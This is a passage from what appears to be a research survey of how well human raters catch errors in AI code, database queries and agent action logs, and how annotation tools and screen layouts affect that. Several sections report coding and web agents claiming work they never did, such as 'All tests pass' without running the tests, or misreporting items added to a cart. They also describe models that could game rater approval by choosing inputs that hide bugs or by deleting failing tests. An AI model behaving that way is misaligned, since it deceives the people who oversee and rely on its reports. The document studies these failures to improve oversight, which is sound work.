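1. An AI model, Codex, writes many possible queries. The software groups those that behave alike and keeps the 16 most common groups.
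2. The software searches for a small database on which the likeliest queries give different results.
3. A person sees the question, the database and up to six results, and chooses the correct result or "none of the above".
4. The software raises the probability of the queries that produce the chosen result and lowers that of the others. If necessary, it asks again with another database.

The last step uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies each query's earlier probability by the chance that the person would have given this answer if the query were correct. Suppose there are two candidates, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a person who chooses the correct result 80% of the time. If that person picks the second candidate's result, its probability becomes:

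(0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 73%

A single mistaken answer therefore doesn't eliminate the right query.

One faulty query was meant to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. It listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned the names on both lists. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither has both pets. The code looks reasonable even to an expert, but anyone who looks at the small database can see the mistake.

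Eleven university students with no experience of the query language answered 240 questions, with an average of two or three students per question. Each database they saw had about eight records. Individual choices were correct 72% of the time. The students' judgments improved accuracy considerably: the method found the correct query for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex's most common answer.

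The original database experts had also been right 75% of the time, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because the gold labels depended on revealing databases they never saw. The researchers set those labels using their own tool, and corrected 61 of the experts' 240 queries in the process. The dataset's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

The method can't recover from an error that all the candidates share. For 12% of the questions, none of the 16 candidates was correct. A person could reject every result, but the method still had to return a candidate. Side-by-side rating has the same weakness.

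Some inputs also showed that the question itself was unclear. People asked to count Kyle's friends did not know what to do when the database contained two students called Kyle. Others had to add large numbers in their heads, and some found the work so boring that they would not want to do it again.

### Showing values while the program runs

A program's final output can be right for the wrong reason, or wrong in a way that is hard to notice. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that displays each variable's value beside the code and updates it after every edit. Seventeen people, mostly students, used AI suggestions to solve programming problems. Eight had the live values, while the other nine could run the code and add instructions to print any value.

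In one problem, participants had to find the most common pair of neighboring letters in a piece of text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five AI suggestions was correct. Three people without live values submitted a solution that handled ties wrongly, and nobody with live values did. One of the three never ran the code. The other two tried only one suggestion and did not notice the tie.

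One of these people had also relied on a code comment that incorrectly described the code as resolving ties alphabetically. The AI had written both the comment and the code.

In the other problem, about dog statistics, three people without live values ran out of time before deciding which suggestions were correct, so all six failures across the two problems were in the group without live values. This is encouraging, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant on either problem (p = 0.206 for each).

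How people found the tie problem helps explain the result. Five of the eight people with live values found it by noticing that two letter pairs had the same count. Only one person without live values found it by looking at intermediate values. Both groups could get these values, but the group without the live display had to decide what to print, add the print statement, run the program and match the output to the code. The live display removed that work, much as the highlighted route did in the maze experiments.

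The researchers had also supplied a text that contained a tie. If the text had contained a clear winner, the faulty program would have shown correct values on every line, so the display could not have exposed the bug.

People with live values also spent less time reading the suggestions. On the dog problem, the typical share fell from 30% to 14%, and one participant said, "I was just looking at the runtime values on the side." Reading less is efficient when the program has to work only for the input on the screen, but it is riskier when other people will run the program on inputs the reviewer never tried.

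### Inputs that expose a bug and inputs that hide it

The bugs in these experiments show how narrow the right choice of input can be:

| Bug | An input that hides it | An input that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 customers get no discount | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| British shipping cost doubles | A parcel to Canada | A parcel to Britain |
| Old and new column positions swapped | Moving a column one place | Moving a column two places |
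| Query confuses people with the same first name | Everyone has a different name | Two students called Alice |
| Program handles ties wrongly | One letter pair is the most common | Two pairs are equally common |

The column bug is especially easy to miss when running the program. Moving a column one place swaps it with its neighbor, and the result is the same in either direction, so a rater who tries this obvious small test sees the correct result.

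Some faults never appear in a program's output. A program can give the right answers but run slowly, be hard to maintain or handle passwords insecurely. Raters also need to know the right answer to recognize a wrong one. In the shipping example, someone who doesn't know the British rate can't tell that the price is wrong, and the code may be the only place where that rate appears. Reading the code and running it therefore complement each other, although even reviewers who could do both caught fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT did.

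These experiments used bugs that people had planted or suggestions from early AI models, and most of the programs were short, so their catch rates may not carry over to large changes written by current AI agents. Raters will probably still need well-chosen inputs. If a model chooses the example that demonstrates its program, training on rater approval rewards it for choosing one that works, and the rater may never see the level 2 customer. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by having separate software search for inputs on which the candidate programs produced different outputs.

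## User studies of agent action records

Raters also judge AI agents, which carry out tasks such as searching websites, editing files or filling a shopping cart. A rater usually arrives after the agent has finished and has to work out what happened from the action record. For an agent that compares ticket prices, the record might contain:

| Part | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent | Find the daily price and the annual price, then compare them |
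| Descriptions and reasons | The agent | "The youth price is not listed, so I will estimate it" |
| Tool calls | The software that runs the agent | Open the aquarium's website, click "Tickets" |
| Results | The website or program that the agent used | A screenshot of the price list |
| Final message | The agent | "The annual pass saves $100" |

A rater judging an ordinary answer mainly has to decide whether it is right, but a rater judging an agent also has to decide whether the agent did what it reports and whether it did anything else. An agent asked to find the price of tickets could report it correctly but also buy the tickets without permission. If the final message doesn't mention the purchase, the rater can discover it only from the rest of the record.

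That record can be long, and most of it is usually irrelevant. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined the records of 96 web tasks. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but a person needed only about three of them to check the answer. The others were mostly page loads, scrolling and failed attempts. Two researchers spent about 20 hours in total picking out the steps that mattered.

### Reports of work that never happened

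Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with their tool calls in 5,115 sessions from real software projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. They acknowledge that a summary has to leave most steps out, so this figure alone doesn't show that the messages were misleading.

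But some messages also described work that was not in the log. One stated "All tests pass" although the agent had only searched the test files for certain text and never run them. Another reported sending changes to the project's shared copy, but the agent had only checked which files had changed. Some of these claims may still be true, for instance if a developer ran the tests separately. If raters approve false ones, the result is deceptive inflation.

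It is unclear how common these reports are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an AI judge to check claims against the log when simple matching rules could not settle them. In a sample of 99 such claims, the judge accepted 67% and a person accepted only 36%, so they drew no conclusion from the judge's verdicts.

They also found that final messages resembled the original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. Their measure produces part of this pattern because it subtracts the message's fit to the log from its fit to the plan. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the message can't fit the plan better than it fits the log. The trend among agents that departed from their plans may still be real.

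In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether people could tell from an agent's text alone whether it had followed instructions about how to work. For example, an agent might agree to open 50 files one at a time and then process them all with a single command. Ten non-experts judged 29 pairs of sessions without seeing the tool calls, but Shin excluded one from the main result because that person had information about the tools. The majority verdict of the other nine did not identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the instructions.

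Shin presents this as confirmation of a theorem that nobody can fully recover an agent's actions from its text, but the theorem does not predict a score of zero. Random guessing among the three categories should have identified about five of the 15. The raters may have shared a bias against calling a session compliant, or misunderstood the categories. AI judges given the same text were right 40–53% of the time on average, so the text was probably of some use. The main result also covers only agents that followed instructions, so it gives no catch rate for those that didn't.

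An agent's stated reasons can also be incomplete, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps, as the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### The pizza order and the aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check agents, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser. The interface displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

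In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent along the way. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the results were:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium | 12 | 10 |

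These results measure the person and the agent together, so they aren't miss rates. In six of the aquarium attempts, for example, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the correct answer.

The one failed pizza order shows that a log can be wrong. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant needed to check the cart, because reading the log more carefully would not have revealed that the agent had misreported its own actions.

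In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed. In a similar task about a children's museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in the state. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the difference to the websites. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency.

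Neither assumption is clearly an error, because the task did not mention where the family lived. Aquarium prices also varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third weekend prices. Such ambiguity makes it hard to set gold labels for agents' work. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had specified something else, and ten of the twelve attempts still ended with a wrong result.

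### Flowcharts, citations and requirement lists

Participants in the first study found the log repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart displayed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with linked phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
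- A requirement list set out what had to be true for the answer to be right and marked which requirements the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for instance that the family wanted no guest passes.

Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the first study, used these summaries to check finished tasks. They could also open the full log.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers recognized | Average time per task |
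|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirement list | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The requirement list did best, but each design had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's wrong answers may have been harder to spot. The differences could also be luck, since the percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23.

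Scoring also varied between the designs. Participants could answer that they had too little information to decide. The researchers counted this as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. This probably raised the score for citations.

People also spent longer with the requirement list and went back to the full log more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for citations). The list may have worked partly because it led people to look at the original evidence. Some found it confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events.

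The list could also contain false check marks, because the researchers checked off any requirement that was recorded as met in the agent's log, even when it had not been met. This is realistic because software that builds such a list from an agent's log would often repeat the agent's mistakes.

### Faster checks and more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirement list to the log and linked each entry to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant that the agent had not found enough information. Twelve new participants checked four answers with this design and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

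| Measure | Ordinary log | Log with requirement list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after approving a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after approving a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The paper gives only percentages and averages, but these imply the counts in the first two rows. When the researchers compared the second study's most promising design directly with the log, the catch rate was 54% with both. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

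People recognized wrong answers about 40 seconds sooner with the list, though the 95% interval for this effect includes zero. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their mistake with the list. The interval for this increase in confidence barely excludes zero, so its size is very uncertain.

A project could use the confidence scores to decide which approvals need a second look. With the ordinary log, people were noticeably less sure when they approved a wrong answer than when they approved a right one. With the list, they were about equally sure in both cases, so selecting the least confident approvals would no longer have picked out the mistakes.

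Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. They also note that many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the designs. Raters with less time or patience would depend more on the display.

### What a reasonable process leaves out

In the second study, people often approved a wrong answer because the agent had taken a sensible approach. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". This may explain the flowchart's low score. Suppose an agent has to find hikes that at least three people with children recommend. A flowchart box labeled "read the reviews" looks right even if the agent never checked whether the reviewers had children.

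Other participants trusted an answer because the display contained evidence for it, or checked the parts that were easy to verify. In the third study, many checked the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots but missed an error elsewhere. Recchia and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their freelancers' misplaced confidence in a chatbot's wrong answers.

A record of the agent's actions also gives people little help in noticing what the agent didn't do. One task in the third study was to name the members of Apple's board who had not held top executive positions when they joined. The right answer had three names, and the agent gave one of them. A rater who looks up that person will find that she belongs on the list, but has to go through the rest of the board to discover the missing two.

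In another task, the agent wrongly reported that no film met the user's criteria, so its answer contained no name to check. Participants also worried that the agent might have ignored better sources, and one said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

The question marks in the requirement list were meant to help with this by separating information the agent looked for and didn't find from information that contradicted the answer, a distinction participants in the second study had asked for. But someone first has to notice that information is missing. If the agent never considered a director, its log and any list based on it may give the rater no reason to consider one either.

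### Showing the pages instead of the steps

Zhang and colleagues' HANSEL reduces a record to the web pages the agent relied on. It opens them as working pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the evidence. In one task, the agent searched for the cheapest apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display of the answer and its source links. They could consult the full log with either display. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer themselves.

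When the agent was wrong, participants found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL (68%) and 17 of 28 without it (61%). These figures probably understate the catch rates, because some people may have noticed an error without finding the right answer. By a standard calculation, a study would need roughly 700 judgments of wrong agent answers for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain this small.

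Correct checks took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale, but accuracy did not clearly improve. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants only checked whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were right.

Some of the saving came from people searching less on their own. With the ordinary display, they often repeated the agent's search in their own browser, and they stayed within the tool in only two of 42 correct checks. With HANSEL, they did so in 23 of 46. Repeating a search is slow, but it can turn up a page the agent overlooked, while HANSEL can select only from pages the agent visited. It also failed to select about 14% of the pages that mattered.

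HANSEL makes it easy to see when an agent has answered without looking anything up. For example, one agent answered from memory when asked about the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar. Its display would contain no evidence pages, which should make a rater suspicious even if the answer sounds plausible.

### Finding information and finding errors

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement, but on a different task. The tool splits a log into separate views for the agent's activity, its use of time, its files and its commands. Eight people answered questions about what agents had done while training an image classifier and improving a prompt for medical questions. They took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing log viewer. One or more very low scores with the existing viewer may account for much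 of the difference in accuracy.

Participants knew from the quiz what to look for and where in the tool to find it. A rater judging an agent's work has no question such as "Which step took the longest?" to start from, and has to realize unprompted that a step is missing or that a number is an estimate, then decide whether it matters. A better viewer can shorten the search once a rater suspects a problem, but this study doesn't test whether it helps raters suspect one.

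Software can point out some errors automatically. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a viewer that marks errors in red. In one case from a study with expert users, a participant found three marked errors in an agent's work, including a command whose argument list was too long for the computer to accept. The participant could see that the agent had finished its technical research but had failed to turn it into the requested web page.

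A viewer can easily mark a failed command because the computer returns an error message. The aquarium estimate and the choice of the wrong city produced no such message. A viewer that marks only technical failures could even make these mistakes harder to catch, if raters come to assume that a log without red marks is fine.

Studies of live oversight seem to have similar results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a 2026 comparison of ways to supervise agents that use computers. In that comparison, the supervision method had more effect on how often people were exposed to problematic actions than on whether they could correct them.

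### From users to raters

Unlike paid raters, the people in these studies checked work that they had requested or had to imagine requesting. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. A rater who receives a finished record can only review the results. The rater also may not know what the user wanted, such as whether the family in the aquarium task lived in Washington State.

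Raters have one possible advantage, which is that they may see hundreds of records from the same agent. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study expected to learn with practice where the agent needed checking. For example, a rater who has seen an agent estimate three missing prices might look for more estimates. The studies lasted about an hour per person, which was too short to show whether this happens. If faulty records are rare, the low-prevalence effect could reduce the benefit.

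Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could mark any claimed result for which the log contains no action that verified it, so raters would not have to read the whole log. For example, "All tests pass" would carry a warning if the agent had never run a test. They did not try this with people, and it would work only for claims whose verification leaves a recognizable trace in the log. It would also miss an agent that deleted the failing tests and ran the others.

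## What annotation platforms offer and how raters use them

Many raters work in general-purpose annotation tools, and the people who set up a project decide which of the tool's features raters get. HumanSignal, which sells paid editions of the open-source tool Label Studio, says a project's interface settings determine how annotators see their tasks. Defaults matter because raters may never get a button they need if someone has to switch it on first.

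### Features and defaults

Label Studio's *Pairwise* page describes a control for choosing between two items, and the settings it lists don't include a tie. Label Studio's *Side-by-Side LLM Output Comparison* applies the same idea to two model answers. Potato is a tool that came out of academic research. Its *Pairwise Annotation* page describes two clickable tiles and an optional "No preference" button. In its *Multi-Dimensional Pairwise Comparison*, raters choose separately for each quality. Its *Agent Evaluation Guide* lists ready-made examples for agent logs and citations.

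*Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) presents a more specialized tool, mainly for rating translations. HumanSignal's *Agent Evaluation* template and Datadog's *Annotation Queues* are for agent logs. Label Studio's *Skipping tasks* covers items that a rater doesn't want to judge.

| What the rater can do | What the documentation describes | Faults it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two outputs | Label Studio and Potato: pick the better one | Faults in only one of the outputs |
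| Declare a tie | Potato: only if the project turns it on | Faults that both outputs share |
| Compare one quality at a time | Potato: A, B or tie for each, such as accuracy or safety | Factual errors in the better-written output |
| Highlight errors | Zouhar and Kocmi: mark text as a minor or major error, with a tag for missing content | Wrong words, wrong names, omissions |
| Judge sources | Potato: an example for rating retrieved passages and citations | Unsupported claims |
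| Read an agent's log | HumanSignal (paid editions only), Potato and Datadog | False final reports, actions nobody asked for |
| Skip an item | Label Studio: the item goes to another rater | Faults that take knowledge the rater lacks |

Without a tie button, raters who see the same fault in both answers still have to pick one. A "No preference" button avoids that, but the record then looks the same as for two equally good answers. Pearmut avoids both problems because it can show several translations in parallel while raters mark errors in each.

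### How a log appears on the screen

The HumanSignal template shows each step of an agent's work as a card. Raters can mark each step correct, partial or incorrect and rate the whole run good, mixed or bad. They can also score five qualities from 1 to 5, tag faults and write a comment.

In the template's example, an agent has to write one page about changes in EU AI rules, using only primary sources. One card shows the agent's search terms and a preview of the result, which reports eight hits and describes the top one. The rater doesn't see the other seven, so they can't tell from the card whether the agent overlooked a better source. HumanSignal lists no control for running the search again.

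A strip on the left shows each step as a bar, and by default the bar's width depends on how long the step took. An agent can delete a file in a few milliseconds, so a destructive step could have one of the thinnest bars. Technical errors get their own color and a count at the top of the screen. Work that the agent handed to a helper agent is nested under a single card, which the rater has to expand. The project can also hide the agent's reasoning altogether.

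The default fault tags include "hallucination", "missing citation" and "wrong tool", but none is specifically for an action that nobody requested. The default verdicts also have no option for a run that the rater can't judge. Project teams can edit both lists. Raters can leave any part of the form blank, but a blank doesn't show whether they were unsure or in a hurry.

The suggested practice in Potato is to label the agent's thoughts, actions and tool results separately, which makes it easier to tell what the agent reported from what actually happened. Potato can also provide AI-suggested labels or let raters ask an AI about a complicated log. Datadog's tool shows earlier evaluation results next to the log.

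### Skipping and quotas

HumanSignal tells annotators to skip a task they can't complete, for example because they aren't experts in the subject, and to ask their team lead if the screen has no "Skip" button. The button may be missing because a project can disallow skipping, either entirely or for particular items, as HumanSignal's *Skipping tasks* explains. In the open-source edition, an item that every rater skips stays incomplete, which is at least a sign that it may need an expert.

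Other platforms make skipping harder. Encord requires a written reason and logs it as an issue. Kaya Tasks also requires a reason and limits annotators to five skips a day, according to its *What is the Skip Task feature?* The suggested reasons cover unclear instructions, cases missing from the instructions, and labels that don't match the instructions, but not lack of knowledge.

A limit on skips prevents raters from avoiding everything difficult, but it can also make them guess when they don't know. If a rater has five skips and gets 12 medical answers in a day that they can't judge, they have to guess on at least seven, and the data won't show which verdicts were guesses.

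Projects can also send difficult items to experts from the start. In a study of satellite images, Beck found that combining people with a language model could reduce the need for expert annotators, especially when the model's reported uncertainty guided how the work was divided.

HumanSignal's guide for annotators also lists what a team lead normally explains at the start, including the desired output over a given time, target scoring averages and the projected time per task. Output targets are therefore a normal part of such work, but the guide gives no figures, so it's unclear whether they leave raters enough time to check an answer. The guide also doesn't define the scoring averages. If they measure agreement with other raters, a rater who is the only one to notice an error would score lower for reporting it.

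Raters' accounts could fill in some of these details. A rater can report a quota, a missing "Skip" button or a batch of questions in an unfamiliar field, and several independent reports from one project would be good evidence of its rules. But raters can't report errors they never noticed, so their accounts can't be used to calculate the share of errors they catch. Raters with complaints may also be more likely to speak up, and those who need the job less likely.

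### Published rating screens and a Google pilot

AI developers have published some of their rating screens. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, reproduce an OpenAI screen from 2020 for comparing summaries and an Anthropic screen from 2022 for choosing the more helpful chatbot answer. They point out that the accompanying papers hardly discuss how the developers designed the screens or how the design may have affected raters. Readers therefore can't tell whether a different layout would have produced different ratings.

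OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Using the majority verdict of three labelers raised agreement to 77%, but OpenAI prioritized volume and collected about one rating per summary. When people discussed a comparison, agreement reached 95%. Some of that increase may come from one person pointing out an error the other had missed, and some from conformity.

The same paper reports a pilot at Google with six in-house raters, each with at least six months' experience judging summaries. Google paid them by the day, regardless of output, to encourage careful work. On the old screen, they picked the best of five summaries. On the new one, they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked and could click a word to highlight it everywhere in the article and the summaries. Raters judged 500 articles on each screen, with three raters per article.

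Average agreement (kappa) fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one. The task had also become harder and the raters were new to the screen, so the drop doesn't show that highlighting made the ratings worse. Agreement over the last 100 ratings was 0.52, which suggests that lack of practice explains part of the drop.

All six raters praised the highlighting feature in written feedback, but according to the log, one had never used it and another had selected 509 of the 1,836 highlighted words. Gooding and colleagues suggest that raters may have felt pressure to praise the tool because Google employed them. The log also recorded how often raters changed their first choice, which was related to how well they agreed. A project could use these changes to pick out items for a second look.

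### Three experts examine four screens

Calò, Penkert and Mahamood asked three usability experts to examine four screens from published studies of generated text (*Lessons from a User Experience Evaluation of NLP Interfaces*, 2025). The experts judged each screen by seven principles from an international standard, such as whether it explains itself and whether it helps people recover from mistakes. A score of 0 means the screen did not meet the principle, and 2 means it did.

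| Screen | Average score | Some of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the clarity and grammar of a text | 1.19 | Misleading default answers, required fields not marked |
| Rating endings for stories with idioms and similes | 0.95 | Too few examples, no way to clear an answer |
| Comparing two baseball reports | 0.43 | No way back to the instructions |
| Counting factual errors in baseball reports | 0.29 | Long technical instructions, unexplained abbreviations |

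The screen meant mainly for finding errors scored worst. However, the researchers had hosted the screens themselves, and some were missing the submit button. Experts marked two screens down for this under the principle of suitability for the task, and Calò and colleagues acknowledge that those lower marks were unfair. Without that principle, the two baseball screens tie for last place at 0.28, and the other two are almost level at 1.06 and 1.00.

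The experts didn't agree closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34), and the audit did not test whether the problems led to wrong ratings. Some probably could. For example, if a slider starts in the middle of the scale, a rater who never touches it may still record a score. Calò and colleagues plan to redesign one of the screens and compare the ratings from both versions, which would provide much stronger evidence.

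### The same protocol in two tools

Zouhar and Kocmi compared two annotation tools, Pearmut and Appraise, which has long been used at WMT. Ten bilingual people rated translations in both tools using Error Span Annotation, and switched tools after every three documents. Gemini 3 Pro had written three translations of each text, one intended to be perfect, one with minor mistakes and one with major mistakes.

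| Translation | Errors marked per item in Appraise | Errors marked per item in Pearmut |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to be perfect | 0.8 ± 0.32 | 0.5 ± 0.21 |
| Minor mistakes | 3.8 ± 0.91 | 3.4 ± 0.89 |
| Major mistakes | 7.1 ± 1.43 | 6.5 ± 1.08 |

Raters marked slightly more errors in Appraise at every level, but the 95% intervals overlap each time. For the translations with minor mistakes, a rough calculation that treats the two sets of ratings as independent puts the difference between 1.7 more errors per item in Appraise and 0.9 more in Pearmut. Raters also saw different documents in each tool, which could explain the gap.

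It is also unclear which tool's marks were better, because the study had no list of the real errors. Marks on a translation intended to be perfect may be false alarms or may identify real errors by Gemini. Zouhar and Kocmi conclude that people worked at similar speed and depth in both tools. The data fit that conclusion, but the study is too small to rule out a moderate difference in what people caught.

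Raters preferred Pearmut to Appraise, scoring its clarity 8.3 out of 10 against 6.0. They liked its faster response and a layout that made parallel reading easier. A display that matched positions in the source and the translation distracted some raters, but they could turn it off. These preferences may matter more over weeks of work than in a one-hour session.

Pearmut also supports checks with known answers. In a tutorial, the rater gets a warning after a mistake and can't continue until the answer is right. Later checks record a failure without telling the rater, so they can measure attention without training it.

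### One screen or two

The layout can affect labels even when the questions stay the same. In late 2022, Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 online workers label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023).

| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
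| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Workers used each label least often when both appeared on one screen. This may be because people could tick one box and move on, while separate screens made them consider each question. If so, raters may also overlook faults when they choose from a single list of tags, as in HumanSignal's template. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice because it takes fewer clicks.

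The direction of the effect is less certain. According to Kern and colleagues, workers in an earlier experiment by the same group labeled 40.0% of tweets offensive when the task was on one screen and 34–35% when it was split across two. Many of these tweets also have no agreed right answer, so a higher share could mean that workers caught more offensive tweets or raised more false alarms.

Kern and colleagues then trained versions of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. The versions trained on one-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language, but not at predicting hate speech. Their balanced accuracy on offensive language (the average of the accuracy on offensive tweets and on other tweets) was 77%, compared with 79–80% for the rest.

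In a later experiment with emissions values, Beck and colleagues found that participants raised fewer objections when the form required corrections. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. Those who took longer over the whole task missed fewer wrong values but rejected more correct ones.

### What a redesign could not fix

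Raters may also misunderstand their task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with 12 people who had experience grading university work in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading each answer themselves and then comparing their grade with the AI's. All four groups later called this inefficient.

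The way the material was presented contributed to the problem. One participant said that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits". Another looked for answers with undeserved full marks but felt bad about taking points away from students. A reviewer who feels this way may catch overly harsh grades more readily than overly generous ones.

The groups then designed better screens on paper. They wanted to sort answers so they could start with unusual or borderline cases, and several asked to see the AI's confidence. Two groups left out the "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the whole task. That might discourage people from regrading everything, but the record would no longer show whether someone had approved an answer or never read it. The workshops did not test whether any of these designs would help people catch more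 errors.

In a later and longer field study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), eight tutors on a university statistics course spent three months reviewing conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, alongside their teaching. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations per week, which comes to 480 reviews over 12 weeks. The assistant had 2,493 interactions. If each interaction was a separate conversation, the required reviews covered at most 19% of them, and no screen design could have helped the tutors catch errors in conversations they didn't review.

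The tutors found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments had any effect. In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

- Tutors could filter conversations, for example by length.
- They could save conversations for later.
- They received comments on their own feedback.
- They could share conversations with other tutors.
- They could send messages to students.
- The researchers used the tutors' earlier feedback to change the assistant's instructions once.

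Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page most. The filter made the work less dull by letting them choose conversations that interested them, but it could leave duller ones unchecked. One tutor used the student messages to point out errors in particular answers, because the normal form only took feedback on a whole conversation. This suggests that the platform needed a way to comment on individual answers.

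Tutors still couldn't see whether their reviews improved the assistant, since its instructions had changed only once. They also still lacked a common standard for how it should behave. One tutor noticed that they had called something a problem in one chat and "the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a screen can display a standard and show tutors where they disagree, but that someone responsible for the assistant has to set it.

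Without an agreed standard, there are also no gold labels, so nobody can measure what share of the assistant's faults the tutors caught. The researchers examined how the tutors experienced the work, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new features. The study didn't test whether people who find reviewing less tedious also catch more faults, though that is possible.
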